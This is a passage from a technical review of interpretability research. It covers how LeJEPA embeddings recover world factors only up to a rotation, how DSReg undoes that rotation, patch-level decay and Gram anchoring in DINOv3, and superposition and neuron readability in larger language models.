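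These results assume that the labels in future tasks vary smoothly across the embedding. The nearest-neighbor result also assumes that labels are equally likely to change in any direction, so that no property matters more than another. In real benchmarks, labels describe objects far more often than lighting or watermarks. For kernel probes, which weight examples by distance, the theorem identifies the embedding shape that minimizes an upper bound on the worst-case bias, but another shape could minimize the worst-case bias itself. The comparisons also hold the information in the embedding fixed, so a developer cannot use them to decide which information an encoder should keep.

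LeJEPA trains an encoder towards this shape by combining two losses. One pulls the embeddings of different crops of an image towards their average. The other, SIGReg, projects a batch of embeddings onto random directions and measures how far the values along each direction depart from a standard bell curve. If the values follow that curve in every direction, the whole distribution is an isotropic Gaussian. Balestriero and LeCun recommend 1,024 directions, which the method redraws at each training step.

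The objective works well in practice. A linear probe on a frozen LeJEPA encoder reached 79% on ImageNet. On eight other datasets, a LeJEPA encoder with 304 million parameters averaged 79.5%, while an encoder twice as large trained with I-JEPA, an earlier joint-embedding method, averaged 78.5%.

### Recovering the factors up to a rotation

An encoder can have the right distribution without representing the world faithfully. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, identified conditions under which LeJEPA recovers the factors that generated the data. In their model, the world has N independent factors, z, each with a standard Gaussian distribution. The two views in a training pair have related factors:

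z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

Here η is fresh Gaussian noise, and ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how similar the views are. An unknown process turns the factors into images, and the encoder turns the images into embeddings h with N coordinates. Training minimizes the average of ‖h(z′) − h(z)‖² while keeping the embeddings isotropic and Gaussian. Klindt and colleagues prove that this loss is at least 2(1 − ρ)N, and that an encoder reaches the minimum only if h = Qz, where Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection.

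The proof splits each coordinate of h into a linear function of the factors, a quadratic one, a cubic one and so on. Between the two views, the linear part has a correlation of ρ, the quadratic part ρ² and the cubic part ρ³. With ρ = 0.9, these correlations are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. If a fifth of a coordinate's variance came from the quadratic part and the rest from the linear part, its correlation would be 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.882, and its share of the loss would rise from 0.2 to 0.236. Any nonlinear part raises the loss, so the best encoder is linear. Since its coordinates must be uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, it can only rotate or reflect the factors. Every rotation or reflection gives the same loss, because all the factors have the same correlation between views.

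In simulations with up to 2,048 factors, a linear map from the embedding explained more than 99.9% of the factors' variation. The proof requires the embedding to have equal spread but not to be fully Gaussian, and a method that controls only the variances and correlations did equally well. The assumption that the world is Gaussian matters more, because Klindt and colleagues prove that if the factors are independent and change by additive noise, every optimal encoder is guaranteed to be linear only if the world is Gaussian.

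They also tested a simulated robot arm with two joints. When they drew the joint angles from a Gaussian, a linear map recovered up to 95% of the angles' variation. When they instead took the angles from the movements of an arm carrying out a task, probes still recovered about 80% of each angle's variation in the best case, but a linear function of the angles explained at most half of the embedding's variation. As in Kutluozen and colleagues' experiments, probes alone would have made the representation look more faithful than it was.

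A similar guarantee can hold for factors that do not lie on straight lines. A viewing direction lies on a sphere, for example, and a pair of joint angles that wrap around lies on a torus. In *Beyond Gaussian Worlds*, Nicollier, Meinhardt-Llopis and colleagues (2026) prove that an encoder can recover factors spread evenly over a sphere if training pushes its embeddings towards the same distribution. But the recovery is again only up to the symmetries of the space, which for a sphere include every rotation.

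### Position and color in two coordinates

In a world with only two factors, an object's position p and its color c, the encoder might store

u = (p + c)/√2 and v = (p − c)/√2.

As with the toy encoder that mixed redness and size, a linear probe recovers both factors exactly, since p = (u + v)/√2 and c = (u − v)/√2, but each coordinate mixes the two factors. Raising u by 1 with v fixed raises both p and c by 0.71. To move the object one step without changing its color, the examiner has to add 0.71 to both u and v.

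The problem gets worse with more factors, because a typical rotation mixes all of them into every coordinate. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) estimates that after a random rotation of d factors, the correlation between a coordinate and its best-matching factor is about √(2 ln d / d). With 768 factors, the correlation is only about 0.13.

A mixed embedding is no better for probes than an unmixed one, because the pair (p, c) is also an isotropic Gaussian and a rotation does not change the usual probe's accuracy. Every rotation is equally optimal under the objective, including the one that gives each factor its own coordinate, but almost all the others mix the factors.

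### Why an SAE cannot undo the rotation

If the embeddings are exactly Gaussian, an examiner cannot separate the factors after training by studying the embeddings alone. Since p and c are independent and each have a variance of 1, u and v each have a variance of (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. These numbers determine the whole distribution of Gaussian variables with a mean of zero, so (u, v) has the same distribution as (p, c). An algorithm that receives only a list of embeddings therefore cannot determine which of the two encoders produced it, however long the list is.

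This applies to SAEs and to independent component analysis (ICA), which separates mixed signals by looking for directions whose values are far from Gaussian. Rotating an embedding from h to Qh only rotates the SAE's dictionary from D to QD. Because h and Qh have the same distribution here, both dictionaries are equally good for the same encoder. Training will still produce a dictionary, but its directions will depend on the random starting point and the sample. SAEs also assume that only a few features are active at a time, which is false in this world because every factor has a nonzero value in every image. One warning sign that takes little compute to check would be that two SAEs with different starting points learn unrelated dictionaries.

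The impossibility result limits an examiner less in practice, because the examiner usually has the images as well as the embeddings. Given position labels, a probe can find the position direction, so the difficulty is again with properties that nobody has thought to label.

Correlations between paired views could also reveal individual factors. If objects moved quickly but changed color slowly, for example, the embeddings of successive video frames would be more strongly correlated along the color direction than along the position direction, so an examiner could find both directions by measuring these correlations. The theorem rules this out by assuming that every factor has the same ρ.

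### Real embeddings and earlier layers

Real embeddings are only approximately Gaussian, so they may contain clues that the theory excludes. Many properties of photographs are far from Gaussian. A watermark, for example, is either present or absent, and most photographs do not have one. If an encoder stored its presence along one direction, most images would have nearly the same value along that direction and a few would have a very different one. An SAE or ICA might find such a direction.

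SIGReg works against directions like this, but it may not remove them all because it tests random directions. A random mixture of many independent properties looks nearly Gaussian even if none of the properties do. Excess kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are, is 0 for a Gaussian and 3 for a Laplace distribution. In an embedding with 768 independent Laplace coordinates, it is 3 along each coordinate but only about 0.01 along an average random direction. However, Balestriero and LeCun found that SIGReg could correct two badly shaped coordinates among 512 while testing only 16 random directions per step.

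Klindt and colleagues trained LeJEPA on ImageNet and report that its embeddings met the Gaussian target only approximately. Linear probes on these embeddings identified annotated properties of the images with an average accuracy of 67.7%, compared with 58.9% for DINO trained on the same images. The theory predicts this benefit for probes, but probe accuracy does not show whether the embeddings contain enough non-Gaussian structure for an SAE to separate the properties without labels.

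The rotation need not affect earlier layers. If a network ends in a linear layer with weights W, replacing W with QW rotates the embedding without changing any earlier representation. Those earlier representations have no Gaussian target of their own, and most pass through functions that treat each unit separately, so their distributions can differ greatly from a Gaussian. An examiner who cannot interpret the final embedding could therefore train an SAE a few layers back, but would also have to check which of the features found there reach the output.

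The target may not apply to the embedding that people use. In LeJEPA's experiments, Balestriero and LeCun included a projector, an extra module after the encoder, and varied its size separately from the embedding's. If training applies the loss to the projector's output and developers then discard the projector, as Chen and colleagues did with theirs, the remaining embedding can have a different shape from the target.

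### Using the images to find the rotation

Zheng and colleagues found a way to recover individual factors even when the embeddings are exactly Gaussian. Their method, DSReg, uses the fact that different factors usually affect different parts of the data. They define a factor's footprint as the set of observed variables, such as pixels, that it affects. If position affects only pixel A and color affects pixels A and B, there are three links between factors and pixels. After the rotation, u and v each affect both pixels, so there are four links. DSReg looks for the rotation with the fewest links.

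They prove that this recovers every factor, up to order and sign, under two conditions beyond those of the rotation result of Klindt and colleagues. The first is that no two factors have the same footprint. Footprints may overlap, and one may contain another, as in the example with pixels A and B. Allowing this overlap is useful because lighting can affect a whole image while most other factors affect only part of it. If two factors have the same footprint, the method can find the plane that contains them but cannot separate them.

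The other condition is that the effects of different factors on a pixel must not cancel out. If a pixel's brightness is exactly p + c, it has two links to the factors p and c but only one to the mixture u, so preferring the fewest links would favor the mixture. The proof excludes such cases by requiring that no fixed combination of the factors' effects on a pixel is zero in every image. In simulations that blended linear and nonlinear effects, a nonlinear share of about 10% was enough for good recovery.

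Counting links exactly is difficult with noisy data, so the practical version adds up the sizes of the effects:

1. Freeze the encoder and rescale its embeddings to have equal spread in every direction.
2. Choose some images as anchors. For each one, take the images with the most similar embeddings and fit a regression that predicts changes in the pixels, or in a fixed summary of them, from changes in the embedding. Call the resulting matrix of effects B.
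3. Find the rotation R that minimizes the sum of the absolute values in BRᵀ, averaged over the anchors.
4. Use Rh in place of h.

For example, if p changes only pixel A and c changes only pixel B, each by one unit, the sum is 2. If we use u and v instead, each changes both pixels by 0.71 units, and the four effects sum to 2.83.

DSReg does not change the encoder's weights, and linear probes can recover as much as before. Developers could therefore apply it to an encoder they have already trained. Doing the search during training gave no better results.

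Zheng and colleagues tested DSReg on encoders trained with LeJEPA on rendered images. They matched each coordinate to a different factor and averaged the correlations, so a score of 1 would mean perfect separation. DSReg raised the score from 0.625 to 0.958 on images with eight colored patches of varying intensity, and from 0.591 to 0.961 on scenes with eight objects, each moving along its own lane. On 3DShapes, a standard set of simple rendered scenes that they adapted to have Gaussian factors, the score rose from 0.640 to 0.921. PCA and ICA left the factors in the patch and lane images almost as mixed as before, as the theory predicts.

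The benefit was largest when a probe could use only one coordinate. With a handful of labels for choosing the coordinate and fitting the probe, DSReg raised R² for the colored patches from −0.08, slightly worse than always guessing the average, to 0.88. The linear probe on the whole embedding had an R² of 0.918 both before and after DSReg. The separated coordinates also worked better for editing images and controlling simulated robots.

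Recovery remained good in much larger artificial worlds. With 2,048 factors the score was 0.82, while a random rotation would score about 0.09. However, the researchers had designed the footprints in these worlds to be distinct.

Photographs may not meet this condition. A footprint includes every pixel that a factor can affect in any image. If an object can appear anywhere, its position and its color can both affect every pixel, so their footprints are the same. The practical version might still separate them because it uses the size of each effect, but the theorem would no longer guarantee this. Better observed variables could also help, such as measurements of hue and edges, which might respond differently to color and position.

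Photographs also make the regression harder. DSReg needs more neighbors than the embedding has dimensions, and Zheng and colleagues recommend 1.5 neighbors per dimension. For a 768-dimensional embedding, that is 1,152 images similar enough to an anchor for a linear approximation to work. Even large collections of photographs may not contain that many for most images. Because the tests used simulated or rendered data, they are good evidence that the rotation is reversible in principle, but weak evidence that an auditor could reverse it in an encoder such as DINOv3.

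Separating groups of factors requires a different kind of information, which *SplitJEPA* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gets from pairs of images that share some factors and differ in others, such as a robot scene under two camera angles. Part of the embedding must stay the same within each pair, which forces the changing factors into the other part. The paper proves that this separates the two groups as long as the pairs, taken together, vary the changing factors in every direction. The factors within each group can still be mixed. This might be enough for an examiner who wants to know whether a classifier uses lighting, but not for one who wants to name each property it uses.

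### Contrastive learning and non-Gaussian data

Some contrastive objectives can recover individual factors during training. *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (2021) proves that contrastive training recovers the underlying factors if the similarity function in the loss matches how the two views in a pair differ. Zheng and colleagues explain that this guarantee covers individual factors only if rotating the factors would change the distribution of these differences.

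Suppose that position and color change between views by Δp and Δc, which follow a Laplace distribution with probability proportional to exp(−|Δp| − |Δc|). A change of length 1 in position alone has a relative probability of e⁻¹. A change of the same length split equally between position and color has a relative probability of e⁻¹·⁴¹, so it is about two-thirds as likely. The views therefore tend to differ mainly in one factor, which shows which directions correspond to single factors. If the changes were Gaussian, their probability would depend only on their total length, and the two cases would be equally likely.

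The loss also has to depend on this difference. The usual version of InfoNCE compares embeddings by cosine similarity, which stays the same when all the embeddings rotate together. Its loss therefore cannot favor unmixed coordinates, though it could with a similarity function based on |Δp| + |Δc|. So standard contrastive encoders have no general advantage over LeJEPA here. Klindt and colleagues also count InfoNCE among the objectives that push embeddings towards a Gaussian, although less directly than SIGReg.

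The two sets of results depend on opposite assumptions about whether the world's factors are Gaussian. LeJEPA is guaranteed to recover the world linearly only if they are, but then the individual factors are hidden. Factors can be identified one by one if they are non-Gaussian. Nobody can tell from the images alone which assumption is closer to the truth, because the factors are not directly observable.

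If the factors are not Gaussian, developers have a reason to avoid a strictly Gaussian target. They could require only equal spread, which is all that linear probes need, and leave any other structure for ICA or an SAE to find. They could also train towards a sparse distribution, as a variant called Rectified LpJEPA does. But if the factors and their changes are isotropic and Gaussian, a different target would not help, because the mixtures u and v would behave exactly like p and c in every training pair, and an encoder could fit the new target equally well with either.

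## Image-level accuracy that rises while patch-level structure decays

Rotating an embedding leaves a probe's accuracy unchanged, but accuracy can also rise while the internals get worse. The best-documented example is the training of DINOv3, in which a linear probe that classified whole images kept improving while the representations of individual image patches became less consistent. Siméoni and colleagues repaired the damage with almost no loss of ImageNet accuracy. They could detect the problem because they also tested segmentation, but a segmentation score can miss similar problems in other encoders.

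### Patches and the summary token

DINOv3 is a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into square patches, usually 14 or 16 pixels wide, and turns each patch into a vector called a token. A 256-by-256-pixel image gives 256 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The network also adds a token called CLS, which starts out the same for every image. In each layer, every token gathers information from all the others. After the last layer, the CLS token summarizes the image, and each patch token should mainly describe its own part.

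ImageNet accuracy often comes from a linear probe on the CLS token alone, so it does not directly depend on the quality of the final patch tokens. Segmentation scores come from a linear layer on the patch tokens. Examiners also need good patch tokens to find where in an image a feature is active.

### What happened during DINOv3's training

Siméoni and colleagues trained a 6.7-billion-parameter network for a million iterations, each on 4,096 images. ImageNet accuracy rose throughout, but segmentation performance on Pascal VOC, a standard set of labelled photographs, declined after about 200,000 iterations and eventually fell below its early level. Segmentation performance also declined in a 1.1-billion-parameter network.

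The researchers then picked a patch and mapped how similar every other patch was to it. At 200,000 iterations, the map was smooth and the similar patches were in the right places. By 600,000, many unrelated patches had become similar to the chosen one. Patch tokens also became more similar to the CLS token, which suggests they held more information about the whole image and less about their own part.

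An image-wide part shared by every token could spoil the map by making unrelated patches look similar. Suppose two unrelated patches have perpendicular local parts of length 1, and both tokens also contain the same image-wide part, which has length t and is perpendicular to both local parts. The cosine similarity of the two tokens is then t²/(1 + t²), which is 0.2 when t is 0.5 and 0.8 when t is 2. But a linear layer could remove the shared part and segment the image as well as before, so the drop in segmentation performance suggests that the local parts also became weaker or less consistent.

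Siméoni and colleagues saw the problem in networks with more than about 300 million parameters, but smaller ones can have it too. *Exploring Structural Degradation in Dense Representations for Self-supervised Learning* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that segmentation declined late in training with all 16 self-supervised methods tested, mostly on small networks. The size of the decline varied widely. On Pascal VOC, a small DINO network's score fell from 56.3 earlier in training to 45.8 at the end, while MoCo-v3 fell from 42.0 to 5.9 and SwAV from 56.0 to 55.6. DINO also lost 4.0 points when trained and tested on the same dataset, so a mismatch between training and test images does not explain the decline.

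Some developers use label-free measures to estimate how well an encoder will transfer. When calculated from whole-image embeddings, these measures did not help with segmentation. One of them, LiDAR, had an average rank correlation of −0.30 with segmentation over the course of training, so a developer who used it to decide when to stop would tend to choose badly. Dai and colleagues designed a measure for patch tokens instead. It clusters the tokens and is higher when the clusters are far apart relative to their spread and the tokens vary in many dimensions. Its average correlation with segmentation was 0.57. Using it to choose among saved versions of the encoder raised segmentation scores by 3.0 points on average, compared with 3.6 points when choosing with labels.

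### Gram anchoring

To repair DINOv3, Siméoni and colleagues added a loss that pulls the similarities between patches back towards those in an earlier version of the network:

L = ‖XXᵀ − YYᵀ‖²

The rows of X and Y are the current and earlier networks' patch tokens for the same image, scaled to length 1. The Gram matrix XXᵀ contains the cosine similarity of every pair of patches in the current network, and YYᵀ contains the same for the earlier one. The loss is the sum of the squared differences between their entries. If two patches had a similarity of 0.2 in the earlier network and have 0.8 now, they add 2 × 0.6² = 0.72 to the loss, because each pair appears twice in the matrix.

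The loss does not hold the tokens fixed. If a rotation Q changes X to XQ, the similarities stay the same because XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. The network can therefore keep learning as long as it preserves the relations between patches, but the loss cannot separate properties that a rotation has mixed across units.

The researchers introduced the loss only after a million iterations, using the network from iteration 200,000 as the reference. Every 10,000 iterations, they replaced the reference with a running average of the current network. Segmentation improved within the first 10,000 iterations. It improved further when they gave the reference network images at twice the usual resolution and shrank its grid of tokens to match, which smooths out irregular patches. The table compares different references, with segmentation measured on ADE20k, a dataset of labelled scenes:

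| Reference network | Reference image size | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 88.2% | 50.3 | 0.307 |
| Iteration 200,000 | Normal | 88.0% | 53.6 | 0.285 |
| Iteration 200,000 | Double | 88.0% | 55.7 | 0.281 |
| Iteration 100,000 | Double | 87.9% | 55.7 | 0.284 |

A reference from iteration 1,000,000 gave worse results because its patches were already inconsistent. With the best reference, segmentation rose by 5.4 points and ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.2, so the model could have good patch tokens and keep nearly all of its accuracy. In the original training, the image-level loss had come to dominate the patch-level loss.

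Siméoni and colleagues did not test whether people found the repaired features easier to understand. In the clicking experiment, people located DINOv3's features more accurately than DINOv2's, but the encoders also differ in other ways, such as training data.

### Background patches that store information about the whole image

DINOv3's designers had already addressed an earlier problem with patch tokens. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that about 2% of patch tokens in the largest DINOv2 network had norms roughly ten times as large as the others. These outliers appeared after the first third of training, mostly in plain background areas where a patch looks like its neighbors.

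The outliers contained less information about their own patch. A linear probe identified the position of 41.7% of normal tokens but only 22.8% of outliers. However, the type of aircraft in a photograph could be identified from one outlier 79.1% of the time, compared with 17.1% for one normal token. The researchers concluded that the network stored information about the whole image in uninformative patches. An examiner who saw a bright spot over empty sky in a heatmap might therefore wrongly assume that something in the sky mattered.

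Darcet and colleagues gave the network four extra tokens, called registers, to use for storage, and discarded them at the output. The outliers disappeared. Each cell in the table gives the score without and then with registers. Object discovery is the share of images in which an algorithm located an object without labels:

| Encoder | Learned from | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation | Object discovery |
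|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | labels | 84.7% → 84.7% | 38.9 → 39.1 | 11.7% → 27.1% |
| OpenCLIP | captions | 78.2% → 78.1% | 26.6 → 26.7 | 38.8% → 37.1% |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 84.3% → 84.8% | 46.6 → 47.9 | 35.3% → 55.4% |

For DeiT-III, adding registers more than doubled the object-discovery score but hardly changed the classification and segmentation scores. A developer who tested only those two would have missed the problem. Segmentation probably changed little because a trained segmentation layer can learn to work around the outliers, whereas the object-discovery algorithm uses the network's features as they are.

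A later paper, *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026), reproduced the main results for DINOv2 and confirmed that registers remove the outliers, but questioned how much this solves. It also found outliers in some small networks, and patches that drew unusually strong attention from the CLS token without having unusually large norms. The cause of the outliers is still unknown.

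In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) checked whether the patch most similar to the CLS token lay inside a box drawn around the main object. For a vision transformer trained on labels, the patch was inside the box in 42.7% of images when the model had no registers and 41.5% when it had them. For a ResNet, they used the average of all positions in place of the CLS token, and the figure was 68.4%. The transformer's score stayed between about 42% and 44% throughout training while accuracy rose, so its low score was not a result of decay.

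Shi and colleagues attribute this to training on image-level labels, which lets a network spread information about the object into the background. When they let the tokens of a small transformer exchange information only within small windows, the score rose from 50.1% to 59.8%, but ImageNet accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.9%. Gram anchoring did not force such a large trade-off between accuracy and structure.

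### Appearance and correspondence

A patch token can be useful because it contains the patch's colors and textures, or because it makes the patch easy to find again in another view of the scene. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (Weng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures these two properties separately in transformers of four sizes, trained on ImageNet with and without the patch-level loss that DINOv2 and DINOv3 use.

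To measure appearance, they trained a linear probe to predict six kinds of description, including average color, edge directions and texture, from each patch token. To measure correspondence, they cut out a tenth of an image, enlarged it and ran it through the network. For each patch of the enlarged crop, they found the most similar patch in the full image and checked whether it came from the right region.

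The patch loss improved classification, segmentation and object detection at all four sizes, but what it made worse differed between small and large networks. In ViT-B, the second smallest, the segmentation score on Pascal VOC rose from 65.6 to 67.9, but the share of correct matches fell by 16.9 percentage points to 24.8%, and a score for tracking objects through video fell from 61.8 to 55.5. The network more often confused similar objects, such as two overlapping dogs. This does not lower the segmentation score because both dogs have the same label. In the two largest networks, matching improved by three to four points, but all six descriptions became harder to recover from the last layer.

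Weng and colleagues then tried Gram anchoring with two references. One was an earlier version of the same network, and the other came from the run without the patch loss. The results for ViT-B were:

| Reference network | Correct matches | Tracking score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8% | 55.5 |
| Earlier version of the same network | 30.1% | 57.6 |
| Network trained without the patch loss | 40.8% | 61.4 |

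The second reference almost fully restored matching and tracking but changed the descriptions of appearance little. In the larger ViT-L, the same reference made all six descriptions easier to recover but lowered the share of correct matches. The researchers suggest that anchoring preserves whatever relations the reference network has, so it cannot restore information the reference lacks.

These results come from single training runs, so small differences may be due to chance. Each network also saw only about 380 million images, counting repeats, whereas DINOv3's segmentation began to decline after about 820 million. The larger networks might have lost correspondence too if training had continued.

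### What more transfer tests would catch

A developer who added segmentation, object discovery and tracking to a benchmark would have caught most of these problems, but someone has to think of the right test first. *HERO* (Li, Amidi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from pathology, where encoders that analyze microscope images of tissue also pick up differences between hospitals' scanners and stains. Standard transfer tests usually miss this because they train and test a probe on images from the same setting.

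Among the images an encoder places closest to a given image, a robustness index compares how many show the same type of tissue from a different hospital with how many show different tissue from the same hospital. An index of 1 means that only tissue type matters, and 0 means that only the hospital does. On one breast cancer dataset, the index ranged from 0.019 to 0.836 across seven encoders. The encoder UNI2 averaged slightly higher than HERO on a standard set of classification and segmentation tasks (0.793 compared with 0.780), but its index on the breast cancer data was 0.544, while HERO's was 0.836.

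Li and colleagues also used Gram anchoring in a final stage of HERO's training. The average robustness index rose from 0.881 to 0.892 and performance improved on one of two segmentation tasks, but the average correlation between predicted and measured gene activity fell from 0.414 to 0.404. Whether the final stage improved the model therefore depends on the metric. This stage also included more training at a lower learning rate, so anchoring may not be responsible for all of the changes.

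Transfer tests can reveal that a network has lost information about where things are in an image. An examiner also needs to know whether people can understand the network's features, which requires a separate test even if the transfer benchmark is very broad.

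## Whether stronger language models have less readable internals

Language models have even more to represent than image encoders, because almost any fact can help predict the next word of some text. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, warn that as models grow, their capabilities may further outpace people's understanding of how they work. One theoretical reason to expect this is that a model can predict text better if its features share units than if each feature has its own. The direct evidence is less clear. Single neurons seem harder to explain in larger language models, but automatic interpretability scores for SAE features rise with model size, even in models with random weights.

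### Why superposition lowers the loss

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied a very small network in which superposition occurs. It compresses a list x of n features into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then rebuilds the list:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and b is a list of adjustable offsets. The loss is the squared error in x′, weighted by the importance of each feature. Each column of W is the direction for one feature. If two directions have a nonzero dot product, one feature's activation changes the reading of the other, an effect Elhage and colleagues call interference.

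Suppose the network has two units for three equally important features. For simplicity, let each feature be 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, although active features in the paper's experiments take values between 0 and 1. The network could represent two features with one unit each and drop the third. Its best constant guess for the third is p, which gives an average squared error of p(1 − p).

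Alternatively, the three directions could be 120 degrees apart, as in the earlier example with fur, wheels and text. With b at zero, a single active feature causes no error, because ReLU removes the outputs of −0.5 for the other two. Two active features come out at 0.5 each instead of 1, so the error is 2 × 0.5² = 0.5. Three active features cancel out, giving outputs of 0 instead of 1, so the error is 3.

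The average error is 0.5 × 3p²(1 − p) + 3p³, or 1.5p² + 1.5p³. The table compares the two arrangements:

| Chance that a feature is active | Error when dropping one feature | Error with directions 120 degrees apart |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 33.3% | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.017 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.00015 |

Dropping a rare feature causes an error of roughly p, the probability that the feature appears, because the network is wrong whenever it does. With superposition, features interfere only when two appear together, so the error is roughly 1.5p². At p = 1%, this is about 65 times smaller than the error from dropping the feature. This advantage requires ReLU, because without it even a single active feature would cause an error of 0.5, and dropping a feature would always be better.

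The networks that Elhage and colleagues trained followed the same pattern. A network with two units, trained on five features of varying importance, represented only the two most important features when all five were always active. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five.

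The researchers also trained networks with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. Each neuron handled a single feature when the features were always active, but every neuron mixed several when each feature was active in only one input in a thousand.

Next-token prediction creates similar conditions. Text contains far more names, facts and phrases than a model has units. Most of them are rare, but learning one can lower the loss when it appears. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models have information about people with a modest public presence, although each person's name probably makes up less than one in a million tokens.

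In the toy network, a penalty on the size of the activations in h removed superposition but raised the loss. Elhage and colleagues expected a large increase in loss for a real model with a fixed number of neurons. They were less sure about models with a fixed amount of computation. A mixture-of-experts model, for example, runs only some of its neurons on each input, so it can have more neurons for the same amount of computation and may need less superposition.

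Some mixing of features within neurons may also be avoidable. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, a 2022 paper, found that small networks that started training with negative bias terms ended up with more neurons that each responded to a single feature, usually without performing significantly worse. Adding neurons also reduced mixing.

### Superposition and model width

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used a similar toy network in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* to study why larger language models have lower loss. They kept the data the same and made superposition weaker or stronger by changing weight decay, a training setting that normally shrinks weights.

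With weak superposition, the network represents the most common features and ignores the rest. Its loss is therefore proportional to how often the ignored features occur. With strong superposition, it represents all the features, and most of the loss comes from interference. For N directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the largest squared dot product between any two is at least

(N − m) / (m(N − 1))

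This is close to 1/m when N is much larger than m. The more common features in the toy networks had an average squared overlap close to this limit. The loss was also roughly proportional to 1/m across a wide range of feature frequencies, so doubling the width about halved it.

Without superposition, extra width may help much less. In natural text, a word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1/rank. If this held exactly for a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a model that gave each of the 1,000 most common words its own unit would miss words that make up 34% of the text. With 2,000 units, it would still miss 28%.

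Liu and colleagues compared their theory with four families of language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and used the token's vector in the model's last layer as its direction. The average squared overlap between these vectors fell roughly in proportion to 1/m, where m is the model's width. The part of the loss that depended on model size was proportional to 1/m to the power 0.91, close to the predicted power of 1. However, wider models are usually also deeper, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that depth contributes to the loss, so the fit does not show that superposition alone explains how loss changes with width.

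If the theory is right, training that prevented superposition would put a model further behind as it grew, because each increase in width would help it less than it helps an ordinary model. Liu and colleagues recommend encouraging superposition instead, so that smaller models can match larger ones. A developer who followed this advice would be choosing better predictions over units with a single meaning. (Experiments with weight-sparse transformers, which have few connections between units, measure the cost of the opposite choice.)

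But features in superposition can still be readable. Liu and colleagues measured overlap between token vectors, and anyone can look up which token each vector stands for. Interference also decreases as models get wider, which should make a fixed set of features easier for an SAE to separate.

The number of features probably grows with model size, though. *AdaptiveK* (2025) cites earlier evidence that larger language models need proportionally more SAE features for comparable reconstruction. An examiner might therefore find each feature as easy to understand as in a smaller model but have many more to check.

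### Single neurons in larger models

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, OpenAI, 2023) used GPT-4 to write an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2. GPT-4 then predicted each neuron's activations from its explanation, and the explanation's score measured how well the predictions matched the real activations. Only about one neuron in 300 had an explanation that scored at least 0.8. The method worked poorly for larger models, possibly because later layers are harder to explain.

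This finding is now mainly of historical interest. Scores rose when a more capable model wrote the explanations, so today's models might explain some of the neurons that GPT-4 could not. Training the explained model with a different activation function also raised scores, so size was not the only factor. High scores could also be misleading. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found that even the most confident explanations had high error rates, and that the neurons had little causal effect on the model's use of the concepts they supposedly represented.

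Wang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Towards Emergence*, compared neurons in six sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They scored each activation z by how unusual it was for its neuron:

φ = (z − mean)² / variance

They sorted the input texts into categories, such as different human or programming languages, and found the category with the highest average score for each of 1,000 random neurons per model. They then compared the scores in that category with the scores across all texts. The difference shrank as models grew, so neurons in larger models were less closely tied to a single category.

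Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models have fewer neurons with a single meaning. But they tested neurons against broad categories, such as Portuguese text. A neuron that responded only to Portuguese legal documents would seem only weakly tied to Portuguese, because most Portuguese texts would not activate it. The result could therefore mean that neurons in larger models respond to narrower concepts.

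The researchers also tested whether neurons with a single meaning limit a model's performance, as *Learning from Emergence* (2023) had proposed. During training, they penalized the 2% of activations with the highest φ in two middle layers. In the model with 2.8 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 67.7% to 68.0% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, and from 79.1% to 81.5% on SciQ, a set of science questions. On ARC-Challenge, a harder science test, every version of every model scored below the 25% expected from guessing, so the small gains there mean little.

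These gains are weak evidence for the hypothesis. Ordinary dropout raised the SciQ score almost as much as the penalty did, to 81.3%, although dropout had made neurons clearer in Dreyer and colleagues' vision networks. The penalty also does not depend on what the texts mean. If a neuron's activation is 1 on 1% of texts and 0 on the rest, φ is 99 for each active text, whether those texts are all Python code or a mixture of code, recipes and hymns. The training runs were also a tenth of Pythia's usual length, so the effect might disappear with full training.

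### SAE scores for trained and random models

SAEs can separate features that share a neuron, so they should allow a fairer comparison between model sizes. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They randomly chose 100 features from each SAE and had another language model explain them. In a test called fuzzing, that model then read text with some tokens marked and judged whether those tokens fitted the explanation. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

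Scores rose with model size, the opposite of the trend for neurons. However, the larger models also had larger SAEs, because each SAE had 64 times as many features as the model had units. Heap and colleagues suggest that features become more specific in larger SAEs, which would make them easier to identify.

The researchers repeated the test on models with random weights, and the scores again rose with size. Among the smallest models, the trained ones scored higher than the random ones, but among the largest, the scores overlapped. The increase with size is therefore not evidence that larger models have learned more readable features.

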